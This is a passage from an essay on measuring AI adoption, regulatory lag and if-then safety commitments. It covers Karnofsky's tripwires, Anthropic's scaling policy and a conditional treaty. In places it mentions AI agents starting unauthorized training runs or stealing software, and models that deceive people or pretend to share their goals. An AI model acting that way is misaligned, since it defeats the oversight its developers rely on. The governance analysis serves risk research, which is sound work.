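| AI in "any of its business functions" | November 2025 to early October 2026 | Rose from 17.3% to 24.6% |
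| "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" in any business function | From October 19, 2026 | 24.2%, then 25.0% |

The mid-2025 figure comes from the Federal Reserve (2026), and the later ones come from the consultancy Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Much of the jump from 9% to 17% came from the questionnaire's new wording, which let firms count simple tasks such as drafting emails. The bureau's rewording would have triggered a policy with a threshold of 15%.

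The latest change to the survey's wording followed an executive order that renamed AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the first survey with the new wording. Nobody has shown that the wording caused the increase, but the increase makes the small fall in "yes" answers hard to interpret.

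Under the 2025 wording, adoption rose by 7.3 percentage points in 46 weeks, or about eight points a year. At that rate, half of US firms would use AI by late 2029. Adoption is rising faster among larger firms. Willison calculates that use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October. A widely shared chart from September 2025 had appeared to show these firms losing interest, after their figure slipped from about 14% to 12% under the old question, but later growth soon contradicted the idea that AI was stalling.

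Firms' plans may give some early warning. According to TechInformed, firms surveyed in the third quarter of 2023 expected AI use to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. Their forecasts have since improved. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and slightly more than 21% were doing so in the second quarter of 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share expecting to use AI within six months never exceeded 23% between December 2025 and May 2026. Actual use passed 23% by September. If use repeatedly exceeded firms' forecasts, that would suggest adoption was speeding up.

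### How much they use it

Other counts of AI users are much higher. St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) says that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026. The data come from customers of Ramp, a payments company, who are more likely than most firms to use digital tools. Ramp's data are more useful for showing how unevenly firms spend. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that in October the median firm among Ramp's 85,000 customers spent about $16 per employee on AI, while the median firm in the top 1% spent $10,200. Ramp's chief economist estimates that this 1% provides 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. If these few firms changed how they use AI, the results of a survey that counts each firm once would barely change.

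ChatGPT reached 100 million users about two months after its launch in late 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss this statistic because most of those users were curious people trying a new product, and they point out that the total had only doubled a year later. Growth later picked up again, and OpenAI reported 200 million weekly users in August 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. That is fast adoption, although a weekly user may have asked only one question that week.

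Hours of use are more informative than the number of users. Narayanan's slides cite a finding that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. If AI makes each of those hours 25% more productive, total labor productivity rises by between 0.125% and 0.875%, which matches the range he gives.

Intensity is now rising too, at least among OpenAI's customers. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* found that weekly requests to its large reasoning models per active business user grew 3.5-fold between April and November 2026, while requests to all its models grew 1.4-fold. Across 19 types of department, use of the strongest models tended to grow more where a new model had improved more on a benchmark of office tasks, but the correlation was only 0.34, so differences in benchmark gains account for about 12% of the variation in growth. This fits the slow view's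 claim that ability alone doesn't determine use, but the 3.5-fold rise in seven months makes the old figure of 1% a poor guide to how businesses behave today.

### Why output lags behind use

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey. Among organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, the share "scaling" AI agents in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% in a year. The share of all respondents who said AI had contributed to their organization's operating profit stayed at 37%.

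These figures cover different groups, so they contrast less than they appear to. Among smaller organizations, the share scaling agents stayed at 22%. Weighting the two groups by their size in the 2026 sample gives an overall rise from about 24% to 29%, which might be too small to change the share answering yes to a yes-or-no question about profit. Answers to that question also wouldn't show growing profits at firms that had already answered yes. Still, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, and the share of organizations with large profit effects stayed at about 6%.

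Software allows a more detailed test because researchers can follow the work from a line of code to a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, then compared their later work. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

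| Output | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gains shrink because people still have to review the code and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the "elasticity of substitution" between AI's output and later human work is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two have equal weight at a single stage, output relative to its old level is:

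output = (½ × *A*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here *A* is the amount of work reaching that stage and *H* is the human effort available to deal with it, both relative to their old levels. If *A* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Even if *A* becomes infinite, output rises by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, and the full model has several stages, but the example shows how a large increase in new code can produce only a modest increase in finished software.

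Customers may be another bottleneck. New apps became more common in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of the four. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use or most software sold to other businesses. That omission seems to matter, since 32% of respondents to McKinsey's survey said their organizations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with AI.

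### Which should count as the signal

Output is the right test of Narayanan and Kapoor's economic forecast but a poor leading indicator, because the bottlenecks that keep output low can disappear suddenly. In the formula above, getting better at writing code would add almost nothing to output, but if AI also learned to do the reviewing, *H* would rise and output would rise with it. As with the automation of AI research, output would look much the same whether a bottleneck was going to last or was about to disappear.

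Output can also fail to reflect danger at all, since an agent that controls a company's payments can cause a disaster without ever having made a profit. Even on Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, use is a better signal of catastrophic risk than output, as long as only use in tasks where mistakes are serious is counted.

Current surveys don't separate those tasks well. Adoption should be slowest in dangerous work, yet 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses reported using AI in early October 2026, compared with 24.6% of all firms. In finance and insurance, 33.9% did in May. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that most tasks in a risky profession are mundane. A majority of American doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but this included transcribing notes. Only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year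 before. That reply is fair, but the figures supporting it are two years old and need updating.

### How much freedom firms give AI

An employee who asks a chatbot to draft a contract and a company that lets an agent sign one are both "using AI", but the slow view depends on the difference between them. Firms' willingness to let AI act without approval therefore needs its own measure.

Existing data are only rough substitutes. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a special Census supplement from the winter of 2025–26. Among firms that used AI, 57% did so in three or fewer business functions. Two-thirds used it to help people with their tasks, and only 2% reported cutting jobs. In its survey, McKinsey asked specifically about agents, which it defined as systems that can plan and carry out several steps autonomously. Even in information technology,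 where their use was most common, only 12% of respondents said their organizations were scaling them.

Smaller firms seem even more cautious, or perhaps just less equipped. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its small-business program in August 2026. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Among those who used AI, 18% used agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). But 74% had no formal policy on how employees could use AI. Any limits in those firms are a matter of habit and can change without anyone recording a decision.

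None of these surveys covers what an agent may do without permission. A better one would list actions of increasing consequence, such as reading files, changing records, sending messages to customers, spending money and operating equipment, and record whether a person approves each one beforehand, checks it afterwards or never checks it. If the share of hospitals or banks that let agents take such actions unchecked doubled in a year, that would be much stronger evidence against slow adoption than a further rise of ten points on the Census question.

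### Measuring regulatory lag

*Regulatory lag* is the time from a capability's appearance to the date a duty addressing it takes effect. Measuring only to the date a law passes would make institutions look faster than they are, because companies often have years to comply.

The European Union's AI Act is a good case because it covers the uses that matter most to the slow view. Its "high-risk" duties apply to AI that screens job applicants, assesses credit or helps to run critical infrastructure, and they include human oversight. They were due to start in August 2026, with an extra year for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. On July 27, six days before the deadline, a new law postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The same law bans AI-generated intimate imagery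 from December 2, 2026. (Duties on model developers to disclose risks follow a separate timetable.)

| Duty | Starting point | In force | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, original date | ChatGPT, November 2022 | August 2026 | 44 months |
| High-risk uses, new date | ChatGPT, November 2022 | December 2027 | 60 months |
| High-risk AI in products, new date | ChatGPT, November 2022 | August 2028 | 68 months |
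| Ban on intimate imagery | DeepNude app, June 2019 | December 2026 | 89 months |
| Ban on intimate imagery | Wave of images made with Grok, January 2026 | December 2026 | 11 months |

Measures of how slowly regulation arrives depend on when the count starts. Europe banned AI tools that make fake nudes more than seven years after DeepNude publicly showed in 2019 that software could turn photographs of clothed women into such images. The same ban came less than a year after users of xAI's chatbot Grok flooded the social network X with them around New Year 2026. Counting from DeepNude measures how well institutions anticipate harm, while counting from the Grok incident measures how well they react to it. Reacting within a year is respectable for most harms, but it is too late if the first incident kills millions of people.

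ChatGPT is also a debatable starting point for the high-risk duties, since employers used software to screen applicants long before it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT's release, but this early notice did not lead to early protection.

A leading AI model stays at the top for a median of about seven weeks, so the 16-month postponement is long enough for about ten changes of leader. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because a new leader may be only slightly better than the old one, and a duty to keep a human in charge of hiring doesn't become obsolete with each release. Time horizons are a better measure. If they double every four months, they will grow 16-fold during the postponement, and regulators will begin enforcing the rules on systems far more able to act alone than those of August 2026.

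### Toner's adaptation buffer

The time available to adapt to a dangerous AI ability depends on when it becomes cheap and common. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls this period an *adaptation buffer*. It begins when people can clearly foresee that the best models will have the ability and ends when models with that ability are widely available, including to criminals and terrorists.

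The buffer exists because the cost of a given ability falls quickly. The best model at any moment needs a huge computing cluster, but Toner notes that a couple of years later the same abilities can often run on a high-end gaming chip. She argues that governments would need increasingly invasive controls to keep a given ability out of reach forever. They can use the delay to strengthen defenses, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and helping infrastructure companies improve their cybersecurity.

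Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of models with a dangerous ability, and evaluators can lengthen it by getting better at predicting when that ability will emerge. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer for helping novices make known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had announced that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help.

Estimates of how far open models lag behind give a rough idea of the last part of the buffer. In late 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag of open models at about three months. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models, which include many of the best open ones, had trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Both estimates use general capability scores, so the lag for a specific ability, such as designing a virus, could be quite different.

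Suppose evaluators foresee an ability six months before the best closed model has it, and open models follow seven months after that. Defenders then have 13 months before the ability is in open models. A DNA-screening rule that takes two years to come into force would arrive 11 months late, or 15 months late if open models lagged by only three months. A rule that took as long as the EU's high-risk duties would be years late. Much of what Toner recommends doesn't need a law, though, and a health ministry can buy masks much faster than a parliament can regulate laboratories.

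Toner does not claim that this will be enough, and she would be pessimistic if several new threats arrived within a few years. Her argument also covers only misuse by people. She is much less confident that societies could cope with losing control of an AI system by adapting. The buffer would not help in that case, because a developer's own model could cause the harm before any open version existed.

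### Slow rules may be deliberate

A government may regulate slowly because it has decided to wait. If AI's effects are as hard to foresee as Narayanan and Kapoor think, rules written too early may address the wrong problems. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that drastic measures are burdensome even when they work. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though inspectors had a scarce material to track.

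A long lag is therefore weak evidence that institutions are failing. Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 5% chance that they are failing, and would expect a five-year lag with 90% probability if they are and 70% if they are sensibly cautious. Seeing the lag should raise her estimate only to about 6%. Repeated serious incidents with no change in the rules are stronger evidence. If she gives that pattern a 60% chance when institutions are failing and 5% when they are cautious, seeing it should raise her estimate from 5% to about 39%.

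The reasons for a delay also matter. A cautious government can say what it is waiting for, and can hire inspectors and write technical standards in the meantime. The European Commission justified its postponement largely by saying that the standards companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. It may well have been right not to enforce rules that companies couldn't follow, but missing its own timetable is more a sign of limited capacity than of caution. If the standards are still missing in December 2027 and the EU postpones the duties again, it will be much harder to believe that institutions are keeping up.

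## How an if-then commitment is built

Rules can arrive sooner if people agree on them before anyone needs them. An *if-then commitment* is a promise or rule that if a trigger is met, named protections must be in place, and work must be delayed until they are. The term comes from a 2024 paper in *Science* by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea in 2023, and his *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains how such a commitment could work in practice. He is married to the president of Anthropic and discloses that this gives him a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, though he argues that AI companies should face stricter rules than they would set for themselves.

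### From the trigger to the delay

Karnofsky's main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The trigger, or "tripwire capability", is an AI model's ability to advise a malicious novice well enough to give them a substantial chance (Karnofsky suggests more than 10%) of producing and releasing such a weapon.

In a second paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) set out how to choose tripwires. He looked for abilities that might emerge fairly soon and that testers could in principle measure. The possible damage also had to be very high, with a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion or at least a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion. AI-assisted fraud might not qualify, because banks could strengthen their defenses after the first incidents. The protections should also be difficult or slow to build. If a protection is easy and quick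 to build, developers can adopt it as soon as the risk seems plausible, without waiting for a trigger.

The ideal test would give novices basic equipment and the model, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a control group that had only textbooks and search engines. Nobody can run that experiment safely, so testers need substitutes, such as giving people harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat service, which shows where novices most need help and supplies realistic questions for cheaper tests. When Karnofsky wrote, most tests just asked models questions about chemistry and biology.

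A model that can't answer the questions in these simple tests probably can't guide a novice through the whole process, but a model that answers them all may not be able to either. Karnofsky therefore wants developers to prepare "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could practically run. If a model passes those, developers have no practical way left to show that it lacks the ability, and he thinks they should act as if it might have it.

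Because tests are imperfect, a commitment can include a *buffer*, so that developers act when a model is close to having the dangerous ability. Anthropic's original 2023 policy shows how to choose the buffer's size. The company planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. It set the warning threshold about sixfold below the level that worried it. If a model fell just short of the threshold, effective compute could grow at most fourfold before the next test, which would still leave it a factor of 1.5 below the worrying level. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would take about two months to cover that remaining margin. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) suggests watching for abilities that come before the dangerous one as another way to make thresholds workable.

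The commitment then has to say which protections the trigger calls for. In the weapons example, even determined users must be unable to get the dangerous advice from the model, and terrorists must be very unlikely to obtain its *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run it. Someone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A red team of testers can check the protection against misuse by users by trying to get the advice themselves, and should approve it only if they fail. The security of the weights is harder to judge because a single weakness can undermine all the other defenses.

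A developer that can't provide these protections should not deploy the model or even store it. In practice, this probably means pausing development when tests show the tripwire is close. The threat of delay gives the developer a reason to start building the protections early. Karnofsky hoped that companies would then compete over safeguards as well as abilities, since a company without safeguards could not release its best model.

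Someone also has to check that the developer keeps its commitments. In 2024, Karnofsky expected one or two years of voluntary commitments, followed by industry standards and outside audits. He thought governments might be able to start writing regulations based on tested practices in about 2026. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published detailed if-then policies, which they have since applied and revised.

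### The escape clause

If a careful developer pauses and a careless one builds the dangerous model anyway, the careful developer loses its lead without preventing the danger. Karnofsky therefore accepts that early, voluntary commitments can contain an *escape clause*, which lets a developer stop complying if a rival that doesn't follow the rules is close to building more capable models.

METR's suggested wording is stricter. A developer may continue only if it has strong reason to think that others are going ahead with comparably dangerous models and has exhausted other ways to reduce the risk. It must also work with governments on immediate limits for every developer, including itself. It must tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work is no longer safe and that it should be accountable for deciding to proceed.

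Under either version, the strength of the commitment depends on the least careful competitor. Suppose a company has five serious rivals and each has an 80% chance of following similar rules. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five do so is only about 33%, which leaves a 67% chance that the company can invoke the clause. Companies also have to guess what their rivals are doing in private, so two companies that would both prefer to pause could each continue because they wrongly believe the other is continuing.

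In 2024, Karnofsky hoped this situation was not imminent, because the few developers likely to build the next generation of leading models had all shown interest in such commitments. He saw regulation, and probably international coordination, as the long-term answer. Until then, METR's wording has an advantage over the looser version. A company would be embarrassed to announce that its own work was unsafe, so it would be less likely to use the clause as an excuse.

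### Can people who disagree sign the same commitment?

Karnofsky argues that an if-then commitment is a good compromise between people who expect a dangerous ability soon and people who think it is very far off. The first group expects to get important protections, while the second believes it is agreeing to little more than some testing. An article in Transformer makes the same argument and calls the approach "worldview-agnostic".

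A simple model shows how far this works. Let p be the chance that a model gains the ability, and q the chance that this leads to a catastrophe if nobody adds protections. The protections remove a share r of that risk. Let L be the damage from a catastrophe, K the cost of the protections (including any delay) and T the cost of testing. The commitment is worth signing if:

p × (q × r × L − K) > T

Karnofsky is right at least that people who disagree completely about timing can still both sign an if-then commitment if testing costs almost nothing. They have different values of p, but in that case p makes no difference to whether the left side is positive.

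Disagreement about costs and danger, however, can change whether someone should sign, because it affects the terms inside the brackets. Suppose the protections cost $5 billion and remove 80% of the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Someone who puts q at 1% expects the protections to save $8 billion, so she should sign. Someone who puts it at 0.1% expects them to save only $0.8 billion and should refuse, however unlikely he thinks the trigger is. The break-even value of q is about 0.6%. A skeptic who thinks that hospitals, police and other outside defenses would contain a dangerous model might well put q below that.

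False alarms make the disagreement about timing matter again. Suppose two people both put q at 1% and disagree only about how soon the ability will arrive. Suppose also that a test flags 90% of models that have the ability and 5% of models that don't.

| | Expects the ability soon | Expects it much later |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next model has it | 30% | 1% |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 89% | 15% |
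| Expected savings from protections after one alarm | $7.1 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Expected savings after a second, independent alarm | $7.9 billion | $6.1 billion |

After one alarm, only the person who expects the ability soon would want to spend $5 billion. The other would think the alarm was probably false. After a second alarm from an independent, equally accurate test, both would want to spend the money. The compromise can therefore withstand false alarms if the first alarm leads only to harder tests, and the expensive protections are required only once those tests confirm it. This would not work if the second test had the same faults as the first.

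People who support the general idea can still disagree about the threshold. Karnofsky's example doesn't specify how much damage counts as catastrophic, and he says that whether any such commitment is wise depends on details like this. Two parties could sign the same sentence and later discover that one meant thousands of deaths and the other millions. A developer could also accept a strict-sounding tripwire and then choose a test that no model is likely to pass. A real compromise requires agreement on the test and the passing score as well as the wording.

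### A trigger for automated AI research

The weapons example is a capability trigger, so it could go off even if AI progress were slowing and hardly anyone used AI. Most of the six tripwires in Karnofsky's sketch are also capability triggers, covering basic and advanced chemical or biological weapons, broad hacking skills, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, and persuasion.

His sixth tripwire, on AI research, comes closer to a premise trigger. It is met if AI can do all the work of a leading company's main research teams at a similar cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up the improvement of AI capabilities, by any mechanism, compared with 2022–2024. Meeting the second condition would be evidence against the claim that progress will stall, whatever the models can do. But people could reasonably disagree about whether a given speed-up, such as the 1.9-fold one in Anthropic's capability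 index, counts as dramatic.

In 2024, an international group of scientists warned about AI systems that improve themselves or other AI systems without human approval and help. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried to turn this concern into practical advice in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. The paper grew out of a workshop, and its contributors come from Western research groups and Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab.

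They describe two thresholds. AI development reaches the first when AI agents significantly automate or accelerate it, and the second when rapid, autonomous improvement to catastrophic abilities becomes possible. They make four recommendations to developers:

- understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, even as AI takes over that work;
- detect AI agents inside the company that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorized training runs;
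- quickly tell their home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from automated research;
- have security strong enough to stop people and AI systems from stealing critical software once the second threshold is near.

The first threshold is close to a premise trigger because it concerns the use of AI in research and its effect on the pace of progress. A developer could reach it with a model that had no dangerous skills. The developer can also measure it, and several of the CSET workshop's indicators would help, such as the size of the tasks that companies give to AI and the pace of progress in their research. Anthropic's automation index could also help if someone independent checks it.

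The second threshold matters more and is much harder to observe. Clymer and colleagues give indicators for it but propose no specific metric. Knowing whether rapid improvement is *possible* requires a forecast. The clearest proof would be the improvement itself, but by then it would be too late to build strong security. A cautious developer would therefore have to start on the fourth recommendation at the first threshold.

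The authors also call their thresholds communication tools rather than triggers for action. This is sensible because reaching a threshold doesn't oblige anyone to act, and no one has to stop work if the safeguards aren't ready. The paper provides the evidence a premise trigger would need and a good list of responses, but it doesn't link them in a commitment.

### Matching evidence to policy in advance

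Each of Karnofsky's commitments ties one ability to one set of protections. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, including Narayanan, proposes a broader "blueprint" that matches conditions that may arise in society with candidate policy responses. These conditions could be new abilities, as in Karnofsky's framework, or demonstrated harms. The blueprint could in principle also include premise triggers, such as hospitals letting agents make decisions without review.

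Their plan has four milestones. Researchers would classify the ways AI could cause harm, study how much risk AI adds in each case, and classify the possible policies. They would then combine the results in the blueprint. More burdensome policies would need stronger evidence.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, call the milestones "unworkably vague". They say an existing database of AI risks arguably meets the first one already, so nobody could say when researchers had finished. They also object that the article did not disclose that five of the 17 researchers had ties to technology companies. A note added to the article later says that several had unlisted affiliations, but doesn't name them. The complaint about vagueness is more serious, because a blueprint that doesn't say how much evidence is enough leaves the hardest decision until later,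 when companies and governments will have more reason to argue about it.

The group's next article, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), puts more emphasis on obtaining the evidence. It argues that policy should help generate evidence as well as respond to it, and that disagreement among experts can prompt governments to speed this up. The methods proposed in Stanford HAI's interview about the article, *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, include legal protection for independent researchers who test models in good faith, and outside testing before release, with published results that state how much time and access the testers had. These measures would make any trigger more reliable, but the group has still not published the triggers.

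### A conditional treaty

An agreement between countries could reduce the need for an escape clause, because it would bind rivals too. In *Time* in 2024, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that builds on the if-then commitments in the *Science* paper. It argued for preparing early because a single technical breakthrough might bring AGI within months, leaving no time to negotiate.

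*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) sets out the full version, which has two stages. Developers that train a model with more than a set amount of computing power would come under strict oversight, with audits of the model, their security and their management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

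The computing threshold only determines which models to inspect. It is easy to measure, but experts disagree about where to set it. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international agreements that ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference. The threshold also has to change as better methods let developers train the same model with less computing power. One proposal would have governments review it at least once a year, while another would revise it every couple of months. Some plans add a higher limit above which only a joint international laboratory may build models, or ban models above an even higher limit.

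*New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty that triggers a pause when the institutes determine that the risks "have become unacceptable", so the decision depends on their judgment. This lets them respond to dangers that nobody listed in advance, but it gives up much of what makes an if-then commitment useful. If governments haven't agreed what counts as unacceptable, they will have to argue about it just when a pause would hurt them most, and each will be tempted to protect its own companies. The treaty could keep this discretion for unforeseen dangers and add a few fixed triggers that require the institutes to hold a formal review.

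### Objections

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell worry that demanding evidence can lead governments to act too late. They don't discuss if-then commitments by name, but much of their argument applies to such commitments. The available evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are much easier to measure than others. A long record without disaster can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and engineers neglected the warnings partly because of that record. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades asking for more proof before governments acted.

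Casper and colleagues respond by separating rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. Weak evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to require registration, risk assessments and incident reports, because these produce the missing evidence with little burden. For an if-then commitment, this means governments should require the testing now, even if the protections are required only after a trigger is met. Most of their criticism would apply to a commitment that lets companies decide whether and how to test.

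Delay after the trigger is a separate problem. According to the article in Transformer, a law could take another 24 months if legislators start work only when a model crosses a tripwire. If time horizons double every four months, they would grow 64-fold in that time. The response therefore has to be law, or at least a binding promise, before the trigger is met.

A more pessimistic version of the objection is that people will move the threshold. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines promises someone might have made in 2020, such as to pause if an AI system deceived people or pretended to share their goals. It argues that models have since done these things, or nearly done them, and that companies should now pause as if they had made the promise. The example is a little unfair, because it is easy to choose a trigger in hindsight, and a single deceptive answer in a laboratory test is not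 very dangerous. But people in 2020 might well have found such behavior alarming, and it came to seem normal because it arrived gradually. People are less likely to forget a trigger if it has a written threshold and a named person who has to respond.

Others think that policies tied to hypothetical risks are premature. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for regulation based on empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to write and keep safety commitments. But he also said that the state must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

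An if-then commitment answers part of this objection, because the expensive protections apply only after the evidence arrives. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also counts predictions, simulations and attempts to make systems misbehave as evidence, along with harms that have already happened. By that standard, a test showing that a model helps novices with dangerous work is evidence even if no attack has happened yet.

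People who write a response years ahead may choose the wrong one. Karnofsky concedes that today's commitments might look ill-conceived later and that the greatest risks may be ones nobody has thought of. In 2024, he thought it was too early for governments to prescribe particular commitments. The Transformer article agrees and recommends that the law require companies to make and keep commitments, without dictating what they say. That would allow for the uncertainty, but it would also let companies choose their own tripwires. A government could limit this problem by reviewing the commitments every year and setting a minimum standard for testing.

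The hardest objection to answer is that no test can rule out a dangerous ability. A model might show it only with a better prompt, further training or new tools. In the earlier example, someone who first gave a 30% chance that a model had the ability would still give it about 4% after the model passed. Karnofsky accepts that people who think the risks are huge and imminent will probably never find the framework cautious enough.

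The effect of an if-then commitment depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues contrast two positions. Luca Righetti, a researcher who helped Karnofsky with his paper, assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous, so he wants tests whose results would convince almost anyone, such as a hypothetical controlled trial of whether novices could make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety before they continue. If a test is inconclusive, the developer could continue under Righetti's approach but not under Miotti and Wasil's. Miotti and Wasil's rule would stop more dangerous models, but it could also stop harmless ones indefinitely, because nobody yet knows how to prove that a very capable model is safe. A reasonable compromise is for regulators to bear the burden while models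 fail the easy capability tests, and for the developer to bear it once a model passes the hardest ones.

### An example of a premise trigger

The following trigger is an illustration, not an existing proposal. It is for someone who expects low risk because they think progress will be slow. It uses the measure behind Naam's argument, the 80% time horizon on real research tasks.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
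| Claim | AI will become reliable at long research tasks slowly enough to leave years of warning |
| Measurement | Every six months, an independent evaluator samples tasks that the largest developers' researchers gave to AI, estimates how long a skilled employee would need, and calculates the 80% time horizon |
| Forecast | Before the first measurement, a panel of skeptics publishes its median and 80th percentile for each of the next six |
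| Trigger | Two results in a row are above the 80th percentile |
| Missing data | If a developer withholds its data, the result counts as above the 80th percentile |
| Buffer | After one high result, developers must plan the protections below |
| Protections | Within three months of the trigger, each developer must report how much of its research AI does, secure its model weights against theft, and let outsiders test its best internal model for dangerous abilities |
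| Delay | A developer that misses the deadline may not use any more capable model for AI research until it complies |
| Enforcement | A named regulator inspects the developers and can fine them |
| Escape clause | If a less careful foreign rival is close to overtaking, the regulator may suspend the delay for three months and must publish its reasons; the other duties remain |
| End | The protections lapse after two results in a row below the panel's median |

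The skeptics choose the numbers, so they can't complain later that the threshold was too low. They could set their forecasts very high to avoid setting off the trigger, but they would then be saying publicly that fast progress would not surprise them.

A single pair of results has a 4% chance of setting off a false alarm, but over six measurements the chance that at least one pair does so is about 16%. Using the 90th percentile instead of the 80th would cut this to about 5%, but it would also make real acceleration harder to detect. Suppose progress is fast, so that each result has an 80% chance of exceeding the 80th percentile and a 60% chance of exceeding the 90th. The chance of the trigger going off within the first four measurements would then be 90% with the 80th percentile and 65% with the 90th. The 80th percentile seems better, because the protections are reporting, security and testing,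 which would be worth having even after a false alarm.

The rule is still rather slow. Six months pass between the first high result and the second, and developers then have three more months to comply. If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow almost fivefold over those nine months. A government that found this too slow could measure every three months, or require developers to start improving their security after the first high result.

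## What AI companies did when their own triggers were reached

AI companies wrote most of today's if-then commitments for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with a published *safety framework*, a policy that sets risk thresholds and the actions the developer will take when a model reaches them. Twenty companies had promised to publish one, so at least eight had not. Anthropic and OpenAI have both had models reach their thresholds, and their responses show how well companies keep these commitments under commercial pressure.

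### Anthropic's first trigger

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs, and set protections for each level. A model needed ASL-3 protections if it could give someone with basic technical training serious help in making a weapon of mass destruction. If the protections weren't ready, Anthropic would halt further scaling or deployment until they were, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* recounts.

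In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had this ability. The company had not shown that the model had it, but activated the ASL-3 protections as a precaution. These included stronger security for the model's weights and filters that block advice on weapons. The trigger was in writing, the protections were ready, and the release went ahead without a pause. This is roughly how Karnofsky had hoped if-then commitments would work.

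The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists a revision on May 14, 2025, about a week before the company activated ASL-3 protections. After that revision, ASL-3 security no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, but outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic changed it for that reason or because it was about to miss the old one.

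### The end of the pause pledge

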